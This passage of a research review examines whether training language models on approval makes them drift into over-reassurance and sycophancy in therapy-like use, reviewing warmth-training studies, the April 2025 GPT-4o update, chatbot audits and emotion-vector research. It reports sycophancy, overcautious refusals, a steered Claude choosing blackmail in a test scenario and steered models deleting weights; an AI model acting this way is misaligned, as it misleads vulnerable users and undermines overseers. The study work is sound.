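However, the safety measure covers things like preventing harm, recognising a crisis and knowing the limits of one's competence, which have little to do with exposure. A reply that helps the client with panic disorder postpone her exercise could score well on all of them. Six clinicians also judged replies to 100 of the posts, but they compared the original model only with a later version trained on six qualities. They preferred the later version on every quality, but they agreed with each other only slightly about which reply was better overall, and nobody measured whether any patient got better.

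### Training for warmth without using approval

If people reward warmth, a model might learn to agree with them too much even though nobody rewarded agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested part of this idea in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, a separate study from the three-week trial of affirming AI. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations to make them warmer. Its instructions, given in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to add reassurance, validation of feelings and gentle comfort while leaving every fact unchanged.

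Ibrahim and colleagues then trained five models to imitate the warmer responses and tested them on questions with known answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, the average rise was 7.43 points. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.)

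The gap between the warm and original models was larger when users seemed vulnerable or mistaken. It was 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when they suggested a wrong answer, compared with 5.24 points when they expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

The researchers checked several other explanations:

- **Lost ability:** The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.
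- **Shorter answers:** Warm replies were shorter, but allowing for length only reduced the average rise from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
- **Training of any kind:** Three of the models also trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates changed by anything from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13.
- **Weaker safeguards:** The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, did find that training for warmth makes models easier to trick into harmful output, so this may depend on how one tests it.

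Judged by the conditions for drift, the models mostly kept their abilities, became less accurate, and gave more comforting replies. But they changed because they learned from examples that the researchers had made warm on purpose, with no reward involved. So this is not the kind of drift in question, although it could be a step towards it.

Raters preferred a comforting style but showed no clear preference for weaker advice, which suggests that training on their approval would change a model's manner but not its advice. The warmth experiments cast doubt on this, because models trained on warmer rewrites of responses made more errors, even though the rewrites were supposed to keep the same facts. One explanation Ibrahim and colleagues consider is that people who write warmly often also avoid contradicting others.

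A model trained on approval might not acquire warmth in the same way, and answering factual questions is very different from therapy. But the researchers found early signs that warm models also affirm users inappropriately more often when giving personal advice. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

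On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

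The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several rewards OpenAI already combined. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main reward scores a firm reply 1 point above a soothing one, while users' ratings score it 0.5 points below. If the two rewards have equal weight, the firm reply scores 0.25 points higher overall. If users' ratings have 70% of the weight, the soothing reply scores 0.05 points higher. A developer could therefore add a reward that only modestly favors comfort and still lose a protection that had been working.

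OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial also pushed the model towards user approval. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, a forum post, points out that releasing an update only if users respond well is itself a kind of optimisation. A company that never trained on user ratings could still move towards what users like by keeping the popular updates and discarding the rest.

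By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

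OpenAI says that changing the model's instructions removed much of the harm, so the model could still behave better and had not simply become less able. It behaved worse than the previous version, although OpenAI published no figures. It is less clear that training on user approval caused the change. The update also changed the model's use of memory and recent data, and OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The company also mentions that the model reinforced negative emotions, so not all the effects were comforting.

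### Endorsing harm and leaving out a hard step

In most of the examples from GPT-4o and from Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot, the model endorses something false or harmful, but therapist drift is usually an omission, like the postponed panic exercise.

Williams and colleagues measured one kind of omission, missing warnings about consequences. But in therapy-talk these omissions occurred alongside open encouragement, and a warning is at best a small part of treating an addiction. None of these experiments trained a model on approval and then tested whether it still encouraged people to take an effective but unpleasant step in their treatment.

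A model might need less training to start leaving out difficulties than to start endorsing harmful acts. *Position* (2026), an argument for training models to serve users' well-being, holds that rewarding affirmation teaches a model to confuse emotional support with endorsement, and that support can gradually turn into endorsement. Training favours some of the replies a model already gives over others. A safety-trained model will rarely cheer on a theft, but it will often give some replies that mention a difficulty only briefly, and training could favour those from the start. Williams and colleagues scored warnings and encouragement separately during training, so data like theirs could show which changes first.

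Ordinary safeguards would also work better against endorsement than against omission. Safety training and harm filters discourage dangerous advice, but they would not necessarily discourage a kind reply that leaves something out. Even a careful measure of sycophancy could miss such a reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have graders consider whether a user's claim is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is, so that they don't count appropriate agreement as a fault. But a client who asks to be told she is safe may not have made a claim that needs correcting.

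Users may not notice subtle drift either. The GPT-4o update was so flattering that OpenAI saw the problem within days. If an update had made ChatGPT only a little less likely to encourage exposure, a user with panic disorder would have had no reason to complain, because she would not have seen the reply that the earlier version would have given.

Researchers could test for this by changing Williams and colleagues' experiment. The notes would describe someone partway through exposure therapy, who would then ask the model for reassurance just before an agreed exercise. The researchers would train one copy of the model on ratings given while the person was afraid and another on a reward unrelated to comfort. Clinicians would record how often each copy still supported the exercise. The ratings would have to come from people who had been through the treatment, since simulated users would mostly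 reproduce the preferences researchers had written into their instructions.

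## Do deployed models avoid the uncomfortable parts of counselling?

A user with panic disorder can ask a chatbot at any hour, as often as she likes, whether her heart is all right. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), one person's account of using ChatGPT for panic attacks over three years, points out that an agreeable, always-available chatbot can become a new place to seek reassurance. If released models behave like therapists who drift, we would expect them to reassure such users too readily, go along with avoidance and rarely ask for anything difficult. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction, mostly with simulated users.

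### Reassurance

*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analysed 100 Reddit posts about AI from a forum for people with OCD. In 31 of them, people described compulsions that involved AI, such as asking ChatGPT for reassurance, confessing to it or having it make their decisions. Some used it to stop bothering friends or parents. One person wrote that ChatGPT had stopped answering their requests for reassurance, while another said that AI had encouraged their compulsions. Barkhuff found the posts by keyword and was the only person who coded them, so they show that compulsions can involve AI but not how often they do.

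*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that studied quarrels) tested DeepSeek-chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3 in simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 played 50 patients and judged the replies, ending a conversation at the first violation, such as the model guaranteeing that the patient would be fine, taking on the role of a doctor or endorsing self-harm. In one version the patient followed a fixed plan that gradually raised the pressure. In the other, the patient looked for weak spots in the model's replies and pressed on them.

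The models committed a violation in 87.3% of conversations with the fixed plan, after 9.21 turns on average, and in 88% of those with the adaptive patient, after 4.64 turns. Absolute reassurance was the most common violation in both versions, at 56.5% and 48.5% of all violations. Among the patients with panic disorder, every violation was absolute reassurance.

These figures come from tests in which simulated patients tried to push the models into a violation, which most real users are not trying to do. Each patient's profile also listed what counted as a violation. For a patient who harmed herself, for example, the judge looked for replies that treated self-harm as deserved. The mix of violations therefore partly reflects what the researchers told the judge to look for with each patient.

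Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, reached a more favourable conclusion about reassurance. They tested nine models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, in 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played users who each had one of five vulnerabilities, including OCD, and one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or permission to do something risky. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

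Concern was lowest for users with OCD and for users who wanted reassurance or quick relief. It was highest for users with psychosis or mania. Scores also differed a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, almost the lowest possible score. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Because Claude models had played the user and judged the replies, the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, still better than any other model's.

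Both studies included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3, so the choice of models can't fully explain why they disagree. They also measured different things. Cheng, Kang and colleagues counted any absolute guarantee as a failure, while Weilnhammer and colleagues rated how harmful a conversation was. Telling someone with OCD that she is definitely fine would fail the first test, but it probably looks mild next to encouraging someone in a manic state to act on a grand plan. So reassurance could be common and still get low scores for concern. When conversations with OCD users went wrong, the problems tended to involve reassurance, avoidance and dependence more than open harm.

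Clinicians don't agree closely on such judgements either. When 27 of them rated individual exchanges for Weilnhammer and colleagues, their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated judge's but only 0.41 with each other's.

A case in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. A teacher has found a lump near her collarbone and has an appointment to get it checked. She asks for reassurance, not solutions, although she knows that reassurance helps her for "maybe twelve minutes". GPT-4.1, which told her it was honoured to be her "borrowed voice" for now, scored 9.0 on a measure called advice restraint, while GPT-5 scored 4.5.

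The model that did what she asked scores better on this measure. A CBT therapist might also hold back advice and keep her company, but would try not to become someone she relies on for reassurance whenever the doubt returns. A model could improve its score on a measure like this by becoming more reassuring.

### Going along with avoidance

Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, posed as three fictional teenagers to ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, the companion app Replika and several therapy apps. Each teenager asked the chatbot to support two bad ideas. Clark pressed for a clear answer and counted only explicit support. The chatbots endorsed about a third of the ideas. (The text says 19 of 60, but both of the paper's tables add up to 20.)

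None of the ten chatbots supported trying cocaine, and only one supported taking a knife to school. But nine supported a depressed 15-year-old's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without speaking to another human. They called the plan things like "mature" and "thoughtful", and some offered to draft a letter explaining it to her parents.

This result resembles therapist drift more than any other result on released chatbots. The girl had already stopped going to school and seeing friends, and she said her urges to harm herself were weaker when she was alone. So the plan offered relief now but would keep her away from the people and activities she might need to recover. Spending a month in a bedroom can pass for self-care, so its danger is less obvious than that of a knife or a drug. This fits the earlier suggestion that ordinary safeguards work better against dangerous acts than against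 gentle avoidance.

However, the test was small, and Clark alone wrote the cases, held the conversations and scored them. Clark also praised the chatbots for being supportive, which may have encouraged them to agree. The paper doesn't give model versions, so the results describe these products as they were in 2025 and can't be tied to particular models.

### Challenging unhelpful beliefs

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven peer counsellors who spent 18 months writing CBT instructions for language models and trying them out on themselves in 110 sessions. The models included GPT-3 through GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and two versions of Claude 3. Three licensed psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions based on real transcripts.

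One of the 15 kinds of ethical violation they identified was validating unhealthy beliefs. In one session, the client felt that she was a burden and that her father wished she had never been born. The model told her that this was a heavy burden to bear. All three psychologists thought the model had reinforced the belief when it should have helped her question it.

But the practitioners also saw models lecture clients, impose solutions on them and suggest that they had caused their own problems. One model ended a conversation with a lonely user by saying it couldn't help. None of this is comforting, so a tendency to please can't explain all of the models' failures. The study gives no rates, so it can't show whether too much validation was more common than too much lecturing.

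In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026) counted how often models chose to validate. They tested three fairly small open models with 14 simulated clients for ten turns each. At every turn, the model drafted one reply that validated the client's feelings, one that used Socratic questioning (questions that help a client examine a belief), and one that offered an alternative perspective. It then scored its drafts and sent the one it scored highest. Eight reviewers with relevant backgrounds read one transcript per model and said whether they would have kept the reply it chose.

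| Model | Validation | Socratic questioning | Alternative perspective | Reviewers would keep the choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 90 turns | 36 turns | 14 turns | 22.2% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 30 turns | 109 turns | 1 turn | 57.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 115 turns | 25 turns | 0 turns | 47.5% |

The paper concludes that all three models remained biased towards validation, but these counts support that for only two of them, since Gemma 3 chose Socratic questioning in 109 of its 140 turns. All three hardly ever offered another way to see the situation, doing so in just 15 of 420 turns combined.

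Reviewers preferred one of Mistral's other two drafts 58.7% of the time, which suggests that Mistral validated too much, but they agreed with each other little more than chance would predict. The paper also reports that the CBT guidance shifted replies by only about 1.2% to 1.3%, but this score is based on distances between texts, not the share of replies that changed.

*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) gave 19 counsellor models a harder test, with simulated clients who resisted them. An AI judge scored general-purpose models highest on most measures, ahead of models built for counselling. The researchers attribute this to "strategic avoidance", meaning that the clients' mood seemed to improve because the conversation had moved away from painful subjects, not because of therapeutic progress. They had a reason to doubt the judge, since the counselling system they were presenting had not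 come top. But a therapist who drops the exercise and chats about the client's week would produce the same improvement in mood.

Experts in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) had a different complaint about how models handle strains in the relationship with a client. The replies often contained validation, acknowledgement and next steps, but the models offered these too quickly or too generically. Some tried to solve the problem too early, which does not suggest that they were avoiding tasks.

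None of these studies had a released model guide someone through exposure or checked whether it asked about homework the next week. Drifting therapists tend to drop these steps, so the most important comparison is still missing.

Most of the models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The conversation tests do not include Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and newer models may well do better. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that newer versions were generally less concerning than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Developers sometimes publish sycophancy scores in a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, but a good score would not rule out kind replies that leave something out.

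### Do the models lack the skill, or did nobody ask?

If a model comforts people, a lack of textbook knowledge about what else to do seems unlikely to be the reason. The three models in the table answered 75% to 90% of a set of CBT exam questions correctly. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) asked 41 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, what they would recommend for 19 written cases. When the question was open or about therapy, the models recommended CBT in 92.5% of responses for generalised anxiety and 92.1% for social anxiety.

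Naming a treatment is much easier than delivering it, though. Sinha and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-8B, which scored 96% on the exam, but experts rated its replies to clients lowest. A small model may know what Socratic questioning is but judge poorly when to use it. In that case, its comforting replies would reflect limited skill rather than drift.

With the right design, models can help with at least some exposure exercises. *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (2026) describes a chatbot, designed with mental health professionals, that writes vivid scripts of feared situations such as parties and job interviews. Participants felt that it helped them prepare for the real situations. This shows that a language model can produce material that exposes people to what they fear, but not that the chatbot reduced participants' anxiety.

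The user's request matters too. Someone who writes that her heart is racing hasn't asked for CBT, and a model may reasonably take the message as a request for comfort. Flathers and colleagues show how much the question can matter, although their example concerns a drug. Lisdexamfetamine is the only medication approved in the US for binge-eating disorder. When asked about medication, models recommended it in 91% of responses to clinicians and 79% of responses to patients. When asked simply what they would recommend, they named it in 92% of responses to clinicians and 18% of responses to patients.

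So when a patient doesn't ask for information directly, models can leave it out even if they are capable of providing it. Part of the gap may instead be because the clinicians' messages always named the diagnosis and the patients' messages often didn't. Either way, the omission isn't evidence that the models have learned to avoid discomfort.

A missing request can't explain everything, however, because the models that the peer counsellors tested were told to use CBT and still validated harmful beliefs. Some users interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) called their chatbot a "yes-man". The paper argues that a chatbot still validates people by default if it challenges them only when told to and then goes back to validating them. That describes the behaviour fairly, but the default could have come from any stage of training.

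### Comforting text and cautious rules

A model could learn to reassure people from conversations in its pretraining data. Barkhuff cites an analysis of Reddit posts about OCD in which many posts and comments involved reassurance-seeking, even though the community was supportive. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the example conversations developers train on after pretraining could have a similar effect.

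Safety rules may also lead models to avoid uncomfortable subjects, since a developer may prefer a model to say too little about a risky subject rather than too much. *AutoCBT* (2025) compared ways of getting models to answer people's questions about their problems, including a system in which a counsellor model consults several supervisor models. Llama-3.1-70B refused nine of the 100 English questions in at least one of three set-ups. Those nine concerned minors, sex or suicide, and Qwen-2.5-72B answered all of them.

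The number of refusals also depended on the set-up. Llama refused three questions when it answered directly, three when its instructions included CBT principles, and eight in the system with supervisors, a number the researchers then reduced to two. People who needed help didn't get it in these cases, but Llama refused out of caution about the topic, and few users would find a refusal soothing.

In the panic example, a cautious model would send the client to a doctor instead of telling her she was fine. Such caution is common. In Flathers and colleagues' audit, 95% of responses to patients and caregivers advised consulting a professional, compared with 66% of responses to clinicians.

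This is good advice for many users, but the client's doctor has already checked her heart, and sending her back for another check could feed the same cycle that reassurance does. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that overcautious answers to health questions can harm people with anxiety or OCD, many of whom keep asking even though they know it is bad for them.

In Clark's study, nine of the ten chatbots praised a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom and see no one for a month. That looks more like a tendency to agree than caution, because a purely cautious chatbot should have raised concerns about the plan.

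### What happens as a conversation gets longer

A model can also become more comforting within a single conversation. Each reply depends on everything written so far, so a few soothing replies can make another more likely. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that concern rose as conversations went on, though more slowly for OCD than for mania or psychosis.

They then tested whether the model's own earlier replies contributed to this. They took the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7 for concern, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The model's later replies were less concerning than in a copy of the conversation that kept the original reply, and the difference was still there five turns later. This is good causal evidence that one bad reply makes others more likely.

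Developers can reduce the effect. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes an OpenAI test that used conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave desirable responses less often as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

This matters for interpreting Cheng, Kang and colleagues' results, because with the fixed plan their models typically went about nine turns before giving a guarantee or committing some other violation. A model that declines to reassure someone at first and does so later has changed within the conversation, though training may have influenced how easily it changes. To separate these two effects, researchers could send the same request as the first message of a new conversation and again after 20 turns of pleading.

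### Comparing a model before and after training

All these explanations can be true at once, and testing only the released model can't show how much each contributed. Suppose the model supports the panic exercise in 30 replies out of 100. If it did so in 60 before developers trained it on people's preferences, the drop would look like drift. If it did so in only 10, the training improved it, even though it still comforts people too often.

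GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in much more than how OpenAI used human feedback, so the lower level of concern about GPT-5 doesn't show that the feedback helped or that it did no harm. To isolate the effect of that feedback, researchers need to compare versions of one model from just before and just after preference training, along with a copy trained on a different reward.

Researchers would also have to count the right behaviour. *Move by Move* (2026), a scheme for coding what language models do as therapists, defines challenge as examining beliefs or ways of coping that may be keeping someone stuck, and excludes criticism and argument. Researchers could use this category and add separate counts for supporting an agreed exposure exercise and for following up on homework.

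None of the studies of released chatbots described here makes this comparison. Outsiders usually can't make it, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally release earlier versions of their models. The closest comparisons use open models, but Kirk and colleagues' study of a small Llama model didn't measure whether useful challenges became rarer.

*Rolling With Resistance* (2026) reports that training counsellor models on preferences can make them better attuned to the client but less persistent in pursuing the goal. It studies motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change.

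The researchers also wrote instructions for simulating two kinds of bad counsellor. One wants approval and stays warm, but drops the session's goal as soon as the client objects. The other keeps to the goal but argues, moralises and pressures the client. A model that learned only to avoid this second kind of behaviour could easily end up giving in to clients like the first counsellor.

One would expect this trade-off from drift, but it occurred in specialised counsellor models and may not hold for general chatbots. If the preferences used in training reflect a researcher's idea of good counselling, a loss of persistence shows that the training had a side effect. The loss could be attributed to approval only if the preferences came from clients or raters choosing the replies they liked.

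## Does a language model have anything like a therapist's anxiety?

Anxiety is one of the best-documented causes of drift in therapists, although most of the evidence is self-reported. Training on human approval can change a language model's behaviour in the same direction even if the model has no anxiety.

### How reward can replace relief

The reward model's score can reinforce a language model's behavior, as relief reinforces the therapist's behavior in the accommodation cycle. If raters mark down replies that leave a user upset, training will make such replies rarer, whether or not the model feels anything like anxiety.

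The philosopher Iwan Williams (not the Williams of the therapy-chatbot experiment) makes a similar point in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) about a small model that other researchers trained to navigate a maze. The reward came from outside the model and changed its weights directly, so the model didn't need any internal signal that things had gone well or badly. A chatbot trained on ratings doesn't need one either, because the rating arrives after it has finished its reply, and the algorithm adjusts the weights whether or not anything in the model registered the user's displeasure.

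However, reward does only part of what a therapist's anxiety does. Anxiety also acts during the session, before the therapist speaks. The reward model usually plays no part in the released chatbot's conversations, where the weights make soothing replies more probable than they were before training.

This leads to some different predictions. A therapist might soften the exercise because another patient's complaint has left them on edge, but past rewards alone would not make a model more cautious on some days than others. Clinicians interviewed by Hewitt and colleagues also described how therapists can become less anxious as they treat more people. A model with fixed weights could answer a thousand frightened users and be no more willing to encourage the next one.

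It is hard to tell from replies alone whether a model has something like anxiety or has learned what raters prefer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models hedged significantly more in 35 of 49 comparisons when users mentioned their feelings, particularly sadness, loneliness and distress. An anxious therapist might do the same, but so would a model trained by raters who preferred gentle replies when users were unhappy. Some of the hedging may also be appropriate, since gentle wording can help someone accept a difficult suggestion.

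### Tahseen's account of collusion

A psychiatric idea that doesn't depend on the clinician's feelings may fit AI better. *When AI Colludes* (Tahseen, 2026) starts from collusion, the clinical term for accepting a patient's unreliable account without checking it against observation, other people's reports or what is known about the illness. For example, a patient who could be detained in hospital may play down their symptoms, and one who wants a controlled drug may exaggerate them. Accepting an unreliable account unchecked is an error even if the patient is being honest.

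Tahseen argues that something similar can happen in an AI system when three conditions hold:

1. The system receives input from a source whose reliability nobody has assessed.
2. Optimisation rewards agreement with that input.
3. Nothing in the system corroborates the input.

The input can be a rating as well as a message. If the client with panic disorder gives a soothing reply a thumbs-up during an attack, a developer may treat the rating as evidence that the reply helped. But the client can't yet know whether it did, and nobody checks her rating against her treatment plan or asks her a month later whether the reply helped.

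Tahseen thinks the comparison is weakest for pretraining, where the main issue is which text developers include. It is strongest for preference data and for conversations with a released chatbot, where companies optimise for what raters or users approve of.

Unlike a clinician, an AI system has no intent and no countertransference, which is the clinician's emotional reaction to the patient. There is also no relationship between two people, as there is in therapy. Millions of unidentified users share the patient's role. The people who choose the data and label the responses share the clinician's role, and none of them has a professional duty to a particular person. Tahseen therefore calls the analogy "structural rather than psychodynamic".

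Raters have no duty to follow up, which could help explain the missing corroboration. A therapist will probably see the client again and is supposed to ask how the homework went, whereas a rater judges a reply to a stranger and moves on to the next reply.

Tahseen's argument is conceptual and isn't tested by experiment. Collusion is broader than drift, because a model that had always accepted whatever users told it could meet all three conditions without losing any useful behaviour. But the account shows how approval could lead a system to behave badly even if neither the model nor the raters felt anxious.

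### How Anthropic found emotion vectors in Claude

Even if drift doesn't require anxiety, a model could contain something that works like anxiety. The best-known study of emotion inside a language model is *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2026. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

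Williams describes the method. The researchers assembled short stories in which a character experiences a particular emotion, covering 171 emotion concepts in all. They recorded Claude's activations as it read the stories, then calculated a vector for each emotion. For fear, the calculation was:

fear vector = average activation on fear stories − average activation on the other emotions' stories

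The result is a vector, a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers can measure how far the model's activations point in that direction. They can also add the vector to the activations while the model writes, which they call steering. Subtracting the vector suppresses the emotion concept.

The strongest pattern across the 171 vectors closely matched people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (r = 0.81). *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports similar correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two small open models, so the pattern isn't unique to Claude.

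The vectors also responded to what a message implied. When a user said they had taken Tylenol for back pain, changing the stated dose from safe to dangerous shifted Claude's activations along the pleasant–unpleasant scale, even when the model wasn't asked about emotions.

Steering showed that the vectors could affect behaviour. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* reports that activating the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors led to sycophancy. Suppressing them reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher. That would be a poor trade-off in therapy, where the client needs both warmth and firmness.

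A developer who suppressed "calm" to make a model less sycophantic could make it behave worse under pressure. In an artificial workplace scenario, Claude had the opportunity to blackmail someone who stood in the way of its goals. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that increasing "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and that steering the other way reduced it to zero.

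Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the model before and after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining and include learning from feedback. On average, vectors for introspective emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "vulnerable" became more active, while those for expressive emotions such as "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" became less active. The pattern was similar in neutral and challenging conversations, and the researchers interpret it as a change that does not depend on context.

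If training had given Claude something like a therapist's anxiety, we might expect a larger change in difficult conversations than in neutral ones. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of approval, because post-training includes much more than training on approval.

The study uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble human ones and that representations of emotion concepts help to produce. It does not claim that Claude feels anything.

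### Warmth in the model, anxiety in the therapist

Steering Claude towards warmth and calm increased agreement, whereas anxiety seems to encourage avoidance in therapists. A loving reply and a nervous therapist's reassurance might use the same words, but the states associated with them are nearly opposite.

A plausible explanation is that steering towards "loving" makes the model write more like a loving character, and such characters rarely contradict people in its training text. This would fit the experiments in which training for warmth made models less accurate, and it would not require the model to be escaping discomfort. Steering also shows only what happens when researchers change a vector, so Claude's ordinary sycophantic replies may have other causes.

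Results from other models complicate the contrast. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steered Llama 3.1-8B along two scales, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to highly aroused. Without steering, the model agreed with the user's stated view on multiple-choice political questions 78% of the time. Steering towards high arousal raised this to 84%, while steering towards calm lowered it to 61%, contrary to the result in Claude. Steering towards unpleasantness also lowered agreement, to 47%. Fear is both unpleasant and high in arousal, so these results don't clearly predict its effect.

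Sun and colleagues also propose that emotional steering works by changing the probability of particular words. Llama's refusals often begin with "I can't", and its compliant replies with words such as "Here" or "Yes". When the researchers stopped the model from updating its scores for 21 such words as it wrote, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26%, while freezing the scores for 21 random words had no effect. They ran this test only on refusals, but steering could affect sycophancy in a similar way. A vector named after an emotion might then change a model's behavior without working much like an emotion.

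Goldenberg and Gross criticise the term "functional emotions" for a related reason. When people become afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster and their bodies prepare to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross see no such set of changes in Claude and think the vectors are better described as learned concepts of emotions. They would accept that a model has emotions if its emotion-like representations produced sustained changes across several kinds of processing.

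Claude might soften a reply because of something simpler than a full emotion. If an internal representation became more active whenever Claude was about to disappoint a user, and this made Claude back down, that representation would resemble the therapist's anxiety in the way that matters for drift, even if it did not speed up any decisions.

### Are models conflict-avoidant by default?

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) is the most direct search for such a cause. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B to play characters who agree with people for different reasons. One was warm and wanted harmony, another flattered people to win approval, and a third was anxious and wanted to avoid conflict. They put each character through 948 situations involving social pressure and compared the model's activations with those it produced under neutral instructions.

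The neutral model's activations were closest to those of the conflict-avoidant character 84.7% of the time, but its text most often resembled the flatterer's. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model is conflict-avoidant by default rather than approval-seeking, and suggest that RLHF may have entrenched this.

The evidence for this parallel with Waller's "nice" clinicians is weak. The researchers measured which of three sycophantic characters the neutral model was closest to, so one of them had to rank first. The conflict-avoidant character was also the most hedged and cautious, and an ordinary assistant may simply write that way. The researchers also did not compare the model before and after RLHF.

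Jain and colleagues' interventions give little support to the idea that conflict avoidance drives the model's agreement. Adding the main conflict-avoidant directions to the neutral model reproduced only 40% of the change in behaviour, compared with 98% for flattery. Removing them from the conflict-avoidant character barely changed its output, though the model may encode the same tendency in several ways. The researchers say the labels are convenient names and don't show that the model experiences warmth or fear.

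### What would support an anxiety-like cause?

A useful first sign of something like a therapist's anxiety would be a fear-related representation that rises just before a model softens its reply. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found part of this pattern in 25 open models by measuring activations just before each model answered. On a standardised scale, activation along the fear direction averaged +0.38 when users were suffering and +0.16 when users were hostile to the model or threatened it. They did not test whether higher activation led to softer replies.

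The representation could also be tracking the user's fear. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude uses the same emotion representations for itself, the user and fictional characters. A good therapist notices when a client is frightened, so a high reading on a fear vector would not show that the model has anything like fear of its own.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by writing two versions of a message from the client with panic disorder. She would be equally frightened in both, but would beg for reassurance in one and ask for help starting the exercise in the other. A representation of her fear should be about equally strong in both. Something like a therapist's anxiety should be stronger when she begs for reassurance, because only then would a firm reply disappoint her.

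The researchers would then have to change the representation and see how the model's replies changed. Suppressing it should make the model support the exercise more often while still acknowledging that she is afraid. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) suggests a further check. If removing a direction makes a model give in less, adding it should make the model give in more. Random directions of the same strength should do neither. To link the representation to drift, the researchers would also need to show that training on approval had strengthened it or its effect on replies.

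Even this would leave out relief, which keeps the accommodation cycle going. Williams notes that none of the three main studies of emotion-like states in models tested whether a model acts to change its own internal state, as a person does by taking a painkiller. Tagliabue and colleagues came close to testing this when they steered three fine-tuned Qwen models towards a direction for pain. The steered models pressed buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with at most 5% without steering. But they did so even when the button offered nothing in return. The researchers think the steering mostly disrupted the models' usual avoidance of harm, and that the models were not trying to escape the state.

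## Can rating the treatment itself prevent drift?

A therapist's anxiety is hard to measure, and a language model may have nothing like it, but someone can check whether the client is getting the treatment regardless of what causes drift. Clinics do this with manuals, recordings, rating scales and supervision. AI training could do the equivalent by rewarding replies for being good therapy instead of for being liked.

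### Treatment manuals

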